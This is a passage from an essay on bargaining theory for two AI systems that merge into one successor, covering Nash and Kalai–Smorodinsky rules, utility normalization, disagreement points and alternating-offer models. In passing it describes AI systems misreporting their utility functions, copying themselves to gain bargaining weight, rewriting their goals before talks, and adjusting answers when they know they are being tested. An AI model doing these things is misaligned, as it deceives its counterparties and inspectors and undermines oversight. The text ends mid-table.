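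The independence and monotonicity axioms are harder to justify to the merging systems. Each axiom compares the outcomes of two negotiations with different options, but systems that merge once face only one set of options. System A has no reason to care whether the rule would be consistent in a negotiation that will never take place, but it has good reason to care that Nash's rule gives its goal 66.7% of the resources and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule 61.8%. Nalebuff (2019) describes how, in business, each side adopts the account of a fair split that favours it, and a side can choose axioms this way just as easily. In one deal Nalebuff took part in, the other company was 2,000 times larger and could buy ingredients much more cheaply. The two companies had to decide how to divide the $5 million they stood to save.

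The argument for an axiom is stronger if the systems choose the rule before they know which position they will bargain from. For example, a developer might write one bargaining procedure into many copies of a system that will later negotiate with many others. The copies would then use it on the whole range of problems that the axioms describe, sometimes in A's position and sometimes in B's.

All these rules also depend only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, which Kıbrıs lists as a standing criticism of the field. Two negotiations with the same utilities have the same solution, even if A built most of the combined resources in one and B did in the other. A system that thinks its past contribution entitles it to more would have to show that the contribution changes what it could get without a deal.

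### Symmetry and the unequal version of Nash's rule

Nash used the symmetry axiom to express his assumption that the two parties were equally skilled at bargaining, not as a principle of fairness. If one system is much better at negotiating than the other, or can wait much longer for a deal, a symmetric feasible set is no reason to expect equal shares. Treutlein adds that the usual form of the axiom can treat parties alike even when one of them contributes far more to what the group can achieve.

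Kıbrıs notes that without symmetry, the other three axioms still leave only one family of rules. These rules raise each party's gain to an exponent that represents its bargaining power, then pick the outcome that maximizes the product. The exponents add up to 1, and Nash's original rule sets both to 0.5. According to Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed these rules in 1972. The exponents could come from differences in patience or in the risk that talks break down.

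In the running example, the unequal rule gives A's goal a share of 2p/(1 + p), where p is A's exponent and 1 − p is B's. Each system's weight is now proportional to its exponent divided by its gain.

| A's exponent | B's exponent | A's resource share | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.464 | 0.536 |
| 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
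| 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.528 | 0.472 |
| 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.947 | 0.685 | 0.315 |

Under Nash's rule, A and B split the resources equally only if B has twice A's bargaining power. This is because B's goal has diminishing returns and A's doesn't, and the rule favours the party that is less averse to risk.

The unequal rule can justify any split that gives both sides something, because some pair of exponents produces each such split. In a single merger, the systems would therefore argue about exponents instead of weights. This is still an improvement, because an exponent, unlike a weight, keeps its meaning when a system's utilities are rescaled, and the systems could reuse it in later negotiations.

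Exponents also give a workable meaning to Alexander's 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. If each AI values its product in proportion to the number made, and both would get nothing without a deal, exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 produce an exact 60–40 division. The AIs would still have to write that division into the deal or reach it by lottery.

AI systems could try to raise their exponents by copying themselves. If System A arrives as two identical copies and each counts as a party, the product of gains includes A's gain twice. This gives A an exponent of two thirds and B one third, and raises the share of resources for A's goal from 66.7% to 80%. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected unequal exponents with replicated parties. A review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) reports his observation that a player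 can often get more under Nash's rule through a fiction, and treats this as a drawback of the rule. A person would need other people's help to do this, but software can easily copy itself, so two AIs that use Nash's rule would first have to agree on what counts as one party.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't have this weakness. It gives every party the same fraction of its best gain, so a second copy of A changes nothing and A's goal still gets 61.8%. Treutlein regards the same feature as a fault. In his example, two agents with one goal and a third with another divide a surplus, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the shared goal only half, although two agents hold it. Nash's rule gives it two thirds. His objection is persuasive if the two agents are separate people who happen to agree, but much less so if one of them created the other shortly before the bargaining.

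### Is Nash's rule the likeliest common choice?

Treutlein considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate. Each might treat its own decision as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide, and so have a reason to act on a compromise between everyone's goals. They can only do this if they all arrive at the same compromise independently. Treutlein argues that Nash's rule is the best candidate for a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to expect it.

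He gives several reasons. The rule is simple, since it only multiplies gains, and its axioms are plausible. It also follows from more than one set of axioms. For groups of any size, the independence axiom can be replaced with a condition Terje Lensberg proposed in 1988: if some members' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate among themselves, those others should get the same payoffs as before. The rule is also stable, so a slightly wrong description of the problem leads to only a slightly wrong answer.

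The reason most relevant to real negotiations is that the rule doesn't depend on axioms alone. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives the solution both from general properties and from a model of the negotiation itself. Later economists modelled bargainers who take turns making offers. As the risk that talks break down between offers shrinks towards zero, the offers approach Nash's outcome, so two systems that bargained this way would end up there even if they rejected every axiom.

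Treutlein also found that Google Scholar searches consistently returned more than ten times as many results for Nash's rule as for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. He conceded that this may only be because Nash is more famous and his solution was published first, but he still thought it reasonable that other civilizations would find such a simple rule first. The larger literature alone might lead AI systems that learned economics from human writing to choose Nash's rule, since they would all have read far more about it than about its rivals.

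The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has also been proposed more than once. Kıbrıs traces it to Howard Raiffa in 1953, and *An Impossibility Result* mentions both a 1971 proposal by Crott, who based it on experiments, and an attribution to the Russian game theorist Germeier. Not all bargaining models favour Nash's rule. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* studies two new versions of a game in which each side demands a share and the talks can fail if the demands are incompatible. One version leads to Nash's outcome. In the other, which includes a fixed probability of breakdown, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust equilibrium.

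Treutlein's argument is also weaker for a merger than for his original case, in which agents can't communicate and so need a rule that everyone would guess. Two systems that negotiate directly can propose any rule, and A and B would propose different ones. According to Nalebuff, Eric van Damme showed in 1986 that one procedure for resolving such disputes leads to Nash's solution, which gives B some reason to expect that insisting on another rule won't help it.

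How much the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky matters depends on the shape of the frontier. In the running example, it moves less than 5% of the resources. With the 100 tonnes of steel, the frontier is straight and both rules give 55 and 45. With the new process that made (100, 70) possible, the first system would get 100 under Nash and 76.9 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

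## Comparing utility scales that have no common unit

Nash's rule doesn't require comparing System A's utility with System B's, but adding the two utility functions with equal weights does. In the running example, a successor that maximizes this sum gives A's goal 75% of the resources when A's utility is written as x, and 93.75% when it is written as 2x, which describes the same preferences. Nash's rule gives A's goal two thirds in both cases.

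"Equal weights" has no definite meaning until the two utility scales are fixed. A normalization fixes them by convention, dividing each system's utility by a number calculated from that system's own preferences, such as the gap in utility between its best and worst outcomes. If a system doubles its utility numbers, the divisor also doubles, so its normalized utility stays the same.

Economists call this problem the interpersonal comparison of utility. Harsanyi proposed that people who imagined themselves in anybody's position, with that person's tastes, would all have the same "extended preferences", which would provide a common scale. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that this assumption is much disputed even for humans. It is even less plausible for two AI systems if one wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples.

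### Scaling from zero to one

The simplest normalization replaces each system's utility u with (u − worst)/(best − worst), which sets its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the procedure its usual name and showed that it is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used to study voting. A and B already have utilities that run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism gives A's goal 75%.

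Equal weights now mean that moving one percentage point of probability from A's worst outcome to its best counts as much as doing the same for B. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017) starts from such trade-offs and gives three axioms about them that only the zero-to-one rule satisfies. Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by requiring impartiality when two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

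Dhillon and Mertens argue that if two individuals can be compared only by their preferences, the claim that A wants one thing more than B wants another must refer to the other things each might get. Options that nobody will choose must therefore affect the result. This violates Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part of the condition that prevents strength of preference from counting.

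Zero-to-one scaling also violates Nash's axiom of the same name, which is a different condition. Suppose B's goal can use at most 64% of the resources. The old outcome, which gave B 25%, is still available, so the axiom requires the same choice. But B's best utility falls from 1 to 0.8, so scaling multiplies its utilities by 1.25. B gets a larger share because its goal has become easier to satisfy, and A's share falls from 75% to 60.9%.

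Outcomes that neither system can bring about cause the same problem if they count towards the range. If B assigns a utility of 2 to a technology that nobody can build, and that sets the top of B's scale, all its other utilities are halved and A's goal gets 93.75%. If the systems instead normalize over a stock four times as large as the one they own, A's best outcome is worth 4 and B's is worth 2, and A's goal gets nothing.

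### Equal variance

Zero-to-one scaling uses only the two extremes of each utility function. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the danger with Sophie, who gives 1% probability to a moral theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. On zero-to-one scales, lying is as bad under the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is under the second, so Sophie has to tell the truth. She would still have to if she gave the first theory only 0.000001% probability.

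The same problem arises in a merger. The all-or-nothing AIs in Dai's paperclips and staples example have only two grades of outcome. Zero-to-one scaling would give such an AI a lot of influence over a partner whose scale is stretched by a few remote extremes.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose dividing each utility function by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values are spread, so that all the functions have the same variance. If every split of the resources between A and B is equally likely, the standard deviation of A's utility, x, is 1/√12, or 0.289, and that of B's utility, √(1 − x), is 1/√18, or 0.236. B's utilities are bunched towards the top of its scale because its goal does well from a small share, so normalizing stretches them more than A's. The successor then gives A's goal 62.5% of the resources.

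One argument for scaling utility functions to the same standard deviation appeals to a principle of "equal say". A utility function that assigns every outcome the same number has no influence on a decision, so a function's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest indifferent one. With two outcomes, any utility function is a point on a graph, and the indifferent functions form the diagonal. The straight-line distance from the diagonal is proportional to the function's standard deviation, and this holds for any finite number of outcomes. Other ways of measuring distance support other normalizations, including the zero-to-one rule.

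An argument from voting also supports equal-variance normalization. Suppose one utility function gets a tiny amount of extra weight, and nothing is known about the functions it will be combined with. Equal variance is the only normalization under which the expected benefit to that function, measured on the normalized scales, is the same whichever function receives the extra weight. The assumption of ignorance suits a constitution better than a merger, because two systems about to merge will know a good deal about each other's goals.

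Equal variance also requires a probability for every outcome, and the result depends on which probabilities are chosen. If every level of B's utility is equally likely, A's goal gets 73.3%, compared with 62.5% when every split of the resources is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's prior, meaning its beliefs before any evidence, but they accept that comparisons between people require a single fixed set of beliefs. Two merging systems may have different priors, so A and B would have to bargain over which beliefs to use.

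A successor that rescaled the two systems' utility functions for every new decision could prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour normalizing once, over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by their probability. This also lets some decisions matter more to one side than to the other. But before merging, the systems would have to estimate which decisions their successor was likely to face.

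### Armstrong's comparisons

Stuart Armstrong compared several normalizations in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He was most attracted to one that divides each utility function by the gap between its best value and its mean. The mean represents a policy chosen at random, so the gap is what an agent gains by moving from a random policy to the best one. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also interprets the gap as what an agent ignorant of its own goal would give up to learn it.

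The next table applies each method to A and B, treating every split of the resources as equally likely.

| Each utility is divided by | Divisor for A | Divisor for B | A's resource share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus mean | 0.500 | 0.333 | 43.8% |
| Average distance from the median | 0.250 | 0.195 | 59.0% |
| Average gap between two random outcomes | 0.333 | 0.267 | 60.9% |
| Standard deviation | 0.289 | 0.236 | 62.5% |
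| Best minus worst | 1.000 | 1.000 | 75.0% |
| Mean minus worst | 0.500 | 0.667 | 85.9% |

The preferences are identical in every row, yet A's share ranges from 44% to 86%. The methods at the two ends of the table measure the distance from the mean to only one extreme, so they treat a goal and its exact opposite differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for this reason.

Armstrong's own tests favoured the zero-to-one rule, which he called the "dumbest" of the methods. It is the only one unaffected by duplicates in the list of policies. Unlike equal variance, it is also unaffected by facts that nobody cares about. Suppose a system cares about only one kind of decision, and the successor will now learn the colour of some ink before making it. The successor could do one thing if the ink is blue and another if it is black, so the list of possible policies grows. If the colours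 are equally likely, the variance of the system's utility across policies halves, and normalizing then makes its numbers 1.41 times as large as before. The system gains influence over that decision at the expense of a partner that also cares about other things, although neither cares about the ink. Armstrong worried that the zero-to-one rule counts the worst possible outcome, which could invite extortion.

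He had earlier proposed a method that takes account of the disagreement point. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he recalled a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that had looked for a single correct way to weight utility functions and had mostly found that this was hard. He suggested setting each system's utility at 0 for no deal and at 1 for the most it could get if it controlled everything, then adding the utilities.

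In the example with 100 tonnes of steel, the paperclip system would have 30 tonnes without a deal and the staple system 20, so the most they could gain is 70 and 80 tonnes. A tonne therefore counts as 1/70 for paperclips and 1/80 for staples. Because 1/70 is larger, the successor makes only paperclips, and the staple system loses the 20 tonnes it could have had alone. The method also gives the paperclip system an odd incentive to refuse an offer that would raise its own fallback to 35 tonnes and the staple system's to 40, because the successor would then make only staples.

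### Normalizing and adding, or bargaining

Treutlein objects to normalization because a rational party won't join a compromise that it expects to leave it worse off, as one player was in his equal-variance example. Equal variance gives B a utility of 0.61, so B would reject it if it could get 0.7 without a deal. He adds that the objection holds even for parties that commit before they know much about their situation, since they will still have some beliefs about whether the deal is good for them. He suspects that any method that doesn't directly pick a point on the Pareto frontier will have similar problems.

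He also denies that adding utilities counts in a method's favour, since the outcomes of Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximize a weighted sum of utilities too.

A and B could fix the zero-to-one method by counting only outcomes that both prefer to no deal. Suppose B could get a utility of 0.6 alone and A could get nothing. A's utility would then range from 0 to 0.64 and B's from 0.6 to 1. Rescaling and adding gives A's goal 36% of the resources and B a utility of 0.8, so both gain. Nash's rule gives A's goal 34%. The revised method depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, so it is also a scale-invariant bargaining solution, and choosing between it and Nash's rule is another choice between axioms.

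Defenders of normalization can reply that some problems require comparing utilities but have no disagreement point. Sophie can't leave the negotiation between her two moral theories. A government weighing its citizens' interests, or an AI developer weighing its users' interests, can't always determine what each person would get by walking away, and may not want those with the best alternatives to get the most. Normalization is also practical because each system's divisor can be calculated without knowing the others' goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare normalizations with one another and don't claim that normalizing is better than other approaches.

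A voluntary merger has a disagreement point, which is what each system gets if they don't merge, and neither system has to care how strongly the other wants anything. Treutlein's objection is decisive for such mergers, unless the systems agreed to a normalization before they knew what they could get alone.

### Misreported utility functions

Under Nash's rule and all of these normalizations, a system gains nothing by multiplying all its utility numbers by ten. But it can gain by lying about the shape of its utility function, meaning the relative sizes of the utility differences between outcomes.

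Suppose B claims that its utility is 1 − x instead of √(1 − x), so that it seems to value every unit of resources equally and to be less averse to risk than it is. Nash's rule then gives B's goal 50% of the resources instead of 33%, and B's true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707.

B can't get more than half this way if it claims constant or diminishing returns. Nash's rule stops moving resources to B when one more unit would raise B's claimed utility by the same percentage as it lowers A's. With such returns, B's last unit is never worth more than its average unit, so beyond an equal split, another unit would raise B's claimed utility by a smaller percentage than it lowers A's.

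Normalizing and adding utilities doesn't have this safeguard. B could claim that 90% of the resources would satisfy it completely and that it values every unit up to that point equally. On a zero-to-one scale, each unit would then count as 1.11 for B's goal and 1 for A's, so the successor would give B's goal the full 90%. Scaling the utilities to equal variance would have the same result. A could respond by claiming that 89% would satisfy it, and the two could keep undercutting each other until both claimed to want only half.

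According to Armstrong, every method that always picks Pareto-optimal outcomes and doesn't simply obey one party will sometimes reward a lie. He reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt found equal variance to be resistant to lying in certain circumstances if the liar doesn't know the other utility functions, though Armstrong said he didn't fully understand the result.

The early merger proposals relied on AIs proving their source code to each other, and such proofs might also expose false reports. An inspector who could work out B's choices between lotteries from its code would see that B is averse to risk, but would still not find a common unit. Even if the code contained explicit utility numbers, doubling all of them would leave B's behaviour unchanged. With present neural networks, an inspector would have to infer the utility function from behaviour, and a system that knew it was being tested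 could adjust its answers.

Inspection also can't prevent a system from changing its goals beforehand. If B rewrote itself to value every unit of resources equally, its report would be true and Nash's rule would give its goal half, which the original B would prefer to a third. But the successor would serve the rewritten goal and might take gambles that the original B would have rejected. The frontier would also become straight, so A and B would have to write the split into the deal or draw lots. To stop such rewriting, they would have to agree on a date and bargain using the goals they had on that date, and each would need trustworthy records of the other's past.

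### Mediation without utility numbers

An alternative is to stop asking for utility numbers. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator that knows only the direction in which each agent would most like to change the current proposal. The mediator can estimate these directions by suggesting small changes and asking each agent whether it prefers the new proposal. Part of the paper's motivation is that people often learn AI systems' utility numbers from comparisons or design them by hand, and such numbers may rank outcomes correctly but distort the gaps between them.

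They prove that a mediator who knows only which direction each agent wants to move can't always find Nash's outcome or the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. For example, suppose two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first agent's loss is x², the second's is (x − 1)², and each has a loss of 1 if they don't agree. Both rules pick x = 0.5. Squaring the first agent's loss gives x⁴, which ranks the outcomes in the same order, but Nash's rule then picks about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 0.62. The mediator's information is the same in both cases, because the first agent still wants x to go down and the second still wants it to go up.

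A mediator that simply added the two directions would get stuck at its starting point, because they cancel out everywhere between the agents' favourite outcomes. The researchers propose an algorithm that instead multiplies each agent's direction by the distance from the current proposal to that agent's favourite outcome, moves the proposal by the sum, and repeats until the sum is zero. They prove that it converges if the agents' hidden cost functions are smooth and curved strongly enough. Rescaling the cost functions doesn't change the results as long as each agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same. The results also satisfy a condition that is necessary for Pareto optimality and, under stricter assumptions, sufficient.

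For A and B, the pushes balance at an equal split, because A's favourite outcome is x = 1 and B's is x = 0. B can't change this by lying about the curvature of its utility function. Agents whose favourite outcomes are less extreme still have a reason to exaggerate. If one wants x = 0.4 and another wants 0.8, the algorithm chooses 0.6, but the first can get 0.4 by claiming to want 0.

The method also moves the problem of units from the utility scales to the mediator's description of the options, because the distances depend on that description. If the mediator recorded the square of A's resource share instead of the share itself, the midpoint would give A's goal 71% of the resources. Resources measured in tonnes have an obvious description, but a successor's whole plan for the future may not, and two systems could argue about the coordinates just as they would about the scales.

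Two other drawbacks matter for a merger. The curvature of a utility function reflects an agent's attitude to risk, so a mediator that ignores it can't arrange for A to insure B against a bad outcome. The algorithm also doesn't use the disagreement point. If B could get 64% of the resources by itself, the algorithm would still propose giving it half, and B would refuse.

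## What each system gets without a deal, and how patience and risk matter

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both start from what the systems get without a deal, which in the running example has been nothing. Suppose instead that without a deal System A would have a utility of 0.4 and System B a utility of 0.1. A's utility equals its share of the resources and B's is the square root of its share, so 40% of the resources would go to A's goal and 1% to B's. The two would waste the other 59%, perhaps on defending themselves against each other.

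Nash's rule now picks the split with the largest value of (x − 0.4)(√(1 − x) − 0.1), which gives A's goal 76.8% of the resources instead of 66.7%. A gains 0.368 and B gains 0.382. Each system's weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so A's weight rises from 0.464 to 0.509. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both systems the same fraction of their maximum possible gains. A could gain at most 0.59, which would leave B with exactly 0.1, and B could gain at most 0.675. Both get about 59% of their maximum when A's goal gets 75% of the resources.

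| Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share under Nash | A's weight under Nash | A's share under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 66.7% | 0.464 | 61.8% |
| (0.4, 0.1) | 76.8% | 0.509 | 75.0% |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 51.4% | 0.418 | 50.7% |

In the last two rows, the rules differ by less than two percentage points, while switching between the two disagreement points changes A's share by about 25 points. A and B would therefore have more to gain from arguing about the disagreement point d than about axioms.

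### Candidates for the disagreement point

The simplest candidate for the no-deal outcome is the status quo, what each system gets now. Suppose the paperclip and staple systems currently leave each other's piles alone. Each turns 40 tonnes of steel into its product, and the remaining 20 tonnes rust. Nash's rule divides the 20 tonnes equally, so each system ends up with 50. The status quo is the right choice if both systems would carry on as before after failed talks.

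Failed talks might also make them stop trusting each other. The second candidate is therefore the equilibrium of uncooperative play, where each system does what is best for itself given what the other does. If both would start guarding their steel and end up with 30 and 20 tonnes, Nash's rule gives them 55 and 45. Treutlein calls this the natural option for his distant agents, each of which would pursue its own goal with its own resources. This candidate suits systems that can predict each other but can't commit to behaving differently. But an uncooperative game may have several equilibria, and each would lead to a different deal.

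The third candidate is the security level, the most that a system can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Suppose the paperclip system could still save 25 tonnes if the staple system stopped making staples and spent everything on sabotage, while the staple system could save only 10 if the roles were reversed. Nash's rule would then give the paperclip system 57.5 tonnes and the staple system 42.5. Sabotage also hurts the saboteur, so the security level is too pessimistic a forecast of what happens without a deal, unless a system has committed itself to sabotage as a threat. It is more useful as a floor, since no system should accept less than it can guarantee itself.

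These two systems value every tonne equally, so the split depends only on the difference between their fallbacks, not on how much steel would be destroyed if they failed to agree. The difference is 0, 10 and 15 tonnes in the three cases, and the paperclip system gets half of it on top of an equal share.

Sometimes nobody knows what would happen if bargaining failed. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) considers two parties who know only that, if they fail to agree, a fair draw will let one of them dictate the outcome. For A and B, the draw has an expected utility of 0.5 each, so neither will accept less. Soileau discards every outcome that gives either party less than this, imagines the same draw over what remains, and repeats until one point is left. That point gives A's goal 63.0% of the resources. Nash's rule with (0.5, 0.5) as the disagreement point gives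 almost the same answer, 63.1%.

In their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) choose among possible no-deal payoffs by asking what pushes the parties to agree. Talks can fail because a party walks out, an outside event ends them, or the two sides go on disagreeing forever. Finding out which of these determines the shares requires modeling the talks themselves.

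### Taking turns to make offers

Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model in 1982. Two parties divide something of size 1. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses. After each refusal, one round passes and the other party proposes, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay lowers the value of a share. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 values a share received one round later at 90% of the same share now.

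Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan remains its best choice at every point in the talks. This rules out bluffing, because a party can't gain by threatening to refuse an offer that it would do better to accept when the time came.

Suppose the paperclip system has a discount factor δ1 of 0.9 and the staple system, which is less patient, has a discount factor δ2 of 0.8. Both value steel linearly. The paperclip system's share is a when it makes the offer and b when the staple system does.

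- The staple system will offer just enough to make the paperclip system accept. By refusing, the paperclip system could get a one round later, which is worth 0.9a now, so b = 0.9a.
- The paperclip system will leave the staple system just enough to make it accept. By refusing, the staple system could get 1 − b one round later, so 1 − a = 0.8(1 − b).
- Putting the first equation into the second gives a = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2) = 0.2/0.28, or 0.714.

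The paperclip system proposes to keep 0.714, and the staple system accepts at once. If the staple system proposes first, it keeps 0.357 and the paperclip system gets 0.643.

We can prove that no other equilibrium exists with an argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let m be the least that the paperclip system could get in any equilibrium where it goes first, and M the most that the staple system could get in any equilibrium where it goes first. The staple system will accept anything worth more than 0.8M, so m is at least 1 − 0.8M. The paperclip system can refuse any offer and get at least 0.9m from the next round, so M is at most 1 − 0.9m. Combining these bounds, m is at least 0.2 + 0.72m, so it is at least 0.714. The same reasoning with "least" and "most" exchanged shows that the paperclip system can't get more than 0.714 when it goes first.

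The advantage of going first comes only from the length of the rounds. If the systems make offers ten times as fast, they lose much less by waiting a round, and the first-mover advantage almost disappears.

| Length of a round | Paperclip system's share if it goes first | Its share if the staple system goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.643 |
| 0.1 | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Close to 0 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

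The final figure depends only on the discount rates, which measure how fast each party loses value by waiting. The rates are 0.105 for the paperclip system and 0.223 for the staple system, the negative logarithms of their discount factors. The paperclip system gets 0.223/(0.105 + 0.223), so each party's share is proportional to the other's discount rate. Binmore and colleagues note that a party always gains by being more patient.

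Very fast offers can also make the outcome unpredictable. If two parties are dividing a dollar in whole cents and a one-round delay reduces the value of what each is waiting for by less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium, because a party would rather wait another round than give up a cent. The same could happen to two AIs that exchange thousands of offers a second if they had to divide something in large pieces, such as data centres. In the survey's judgement, the problem seldom arises for people because they can usually divide money more finely than they can measure their own impatience.

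The result is much harsher if each party loses a fixed amount per round, such as the steel it spends on guards, instead of a percentage of its share. If the first party loses even slightly less per round than the second, it gets everything. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the second party loses in one round. The party with the larger loss falls a little further behind with each round that the two look ahead, and over unlimited rounds the difference adds up to the whole stock. If the losses are equal and small, many outcomes are possible, and in some of them the parties agree only after a delay.

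Delay can also occur when the parties interact during the talks. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the two sides play a game in each round without agreement, and that game determines what each gets in that round. If they are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including wasteful ones with long delays, even though both sides are rational and fully informed. Two AIs that kept competing while they negotiated would fit this model better than Rubinstein's original one.

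### From patience to Nash's exponents

Rubinstein's model provides the bargaining-power exponents in Nash's unequal rule. As the time between offers shrinks, the agreed outcome approaches the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' utilities, each raised to 1 divided by that party's discount rate. If the parties' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.8, the exponents are 0.679 and 0.321 after scaling them to add up to 1.

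With those discount factors, if A is the more patient system, its goal gets 80.9% of the resources and its weight is 0.534. If B is more patient, A's goal gets 48.6% and A's weight falls to 0.411. If they are equally patient, A's goal gets two thirds, as before.

These utilities have to describe how a system trades resources against delay, whereas the earlier ones described how it chooses between lotteries. We can't separate B's diminishing returns from its impatience by looking only at its choices about delay. A system with utility √(1 − x) and a discount factor of 0.8 makes the same choices about delay as one with utility 1 − x and a discount factor of 0.64. Either description of B gives A's goal 80.9%.

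*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) includes a second version of the model, in which the parties don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a small risk that the talks end for good. In this version, the utilities do describe choices between lotteries, as Nash intended.

With a 10% risk that talks end after each refusal, and nothing for either side if they do, A's goal gets 70.1% when A makes the first offer and 63.1% when B does. With a 1% risk, the figures are 67.0% and 66.3%. Both are closer to Nash's 66.7%, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' utilities. Under a 10% risk, each side's utility when the other proposes is 0.9 times its utility when it proposes, so the product is the same whoever goes first. The two outcomes lie on opposite sides of the maximum and meet there as the risk shrinks.

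If both delay and the risk of breakdown push the parties to agree, each party's exponent is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of its discount rate and the rate at which talks break down. If the paperclip and staple systems would both get nothing after a breakdown, the paperclip system's share is 0.679 when talks never break down, 0.611 when they break down at a rate of 0.1 per round, and 0.525 at a rate of 1 per round. A shared risk of breakdown makes the shares more equal because it threatens the patient party as much as the impatient one.

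This also helps to choose among the candidates for d, the disagreement point. If delay forces a deal, d is whatever the systems receive while they go on disagreeing, like the incomes of a company and its workers during a strike. For two AIs, that might be the status quo. If the main danger is that talks break down, d is what the systems would get afterwards, and the outcome of uncooperative play is the better guess.

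All these results assume that neither party can bind itself to a demand. If the paperclip system could irrevocably commit to refusing anything below 0.9, the staple system could do no better than to accept 0.1. Economists often doubt that people can make such commitments, because it is hard for them to prove they will keep them. Two AIs that could prove their source code to each other, as the early merger proposals assumed, might make such commitments easily. Binmore and colleagues grant that these commitments will matter more than anything else where they are realistic.

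If both sides commit to their demands at the same time, any split can be an equilibrium, because each side does best to demand whatever the other leaves. In 1953, Nash supposed that the parties are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. Each then weighs the gain from demanding more against the higher chance of getting only its fallback. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach the outcome with the largest product of gains.

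### Outside options

A system might also leave the talks for an outside option, such as merging with a third system. In Rubinstein's model, outside options and disagreement points have very different effects, although for a long time economists often treated them as the same.

Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing something of size 1 and exchange offers quickly, so each expects 0.5. If one party can leave at any time and get 0.3 elsewhere, the split stays at 0.5 each, because the other party knows that the first would get less by leaving. If the outside option were worth 0.6, the other party would have to offer 0.6 to keep the first from leaving, but would have no reason to offer more.

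A party with a disagreement payoff of 0.3 receives 0.3 either while talks continue or if they break down, so it has less to lose by holding out. The parties bargain only over the remaining 0.7. Splitting that equally gives this party 0.65 in total and the other 0.35.

The next table gives the results for A and B, if they are equally patient and B has nothing to fall back on.

| Utility A can get without B | A's resource share if this is an outside option | A's resource share if this is its disagreement payoff |
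|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.4 | 66.7% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 90% |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested two predictions about outside options with human bargainers. The prediction that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would take it did well against the conventional one.

Because of this distinction, merging AIs have reason to negotiate what each may do during the talks before they discuss shares. An offer from a third system does little for A unless it is better than what B would give anyway, but factories that A keeps running during the talks raise its share directly. If A's factories earn more than B's, B would want both sides to freeze production until they reach a deal, and A would refuse. War could fall into either category, since a system could fight instead of negotiating or while negotiating.

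The result depends on details of the procedure. It assumes that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. Shaked studied talks in which a party can also leave right after the other side refuses its offer, as when one trader hangs up the telephone on another. That party may then be able to make a credible final offer, though the threat to leave gets it a better deal in only some equilibria. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein call it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten, using a different model, reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

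### Why the more cautious system gets less

A and B have equal bargaining power under Nash's original rule, but B's goal gets only a third of the resources because B has more to lose if talks break down, relative to what it could gain by holding out.

Suppose A and B start from an equal split and A demands one more percentage point of the resources. Getting it would raise A's utility by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51, so A would accept a risk of breakdown of up to about 2% to win it. Losing it would lower B's utility by only about 1%, so B would accept a risk of at most about 1% to keep it, and does better to give way. Once A has two-thirds, another point would raise A's utility and lower B's by about 1.5% each, so neither can get the other to concede more.

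In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen described bargaining as a series of small concessions, each made by whichever side is less willing to risk a breakdown. Harsanyi later showed that these concessions lead to the Nash bargaining solution.

B's share falls further if its utility curve bends more sharply. In the next table, B's utility is its resource share raised to different powers. The original System B has a power of 0.5.

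| Power in B's utility function | Certain share that B values as much as a coin toss for everything | B's resource share under Nash |
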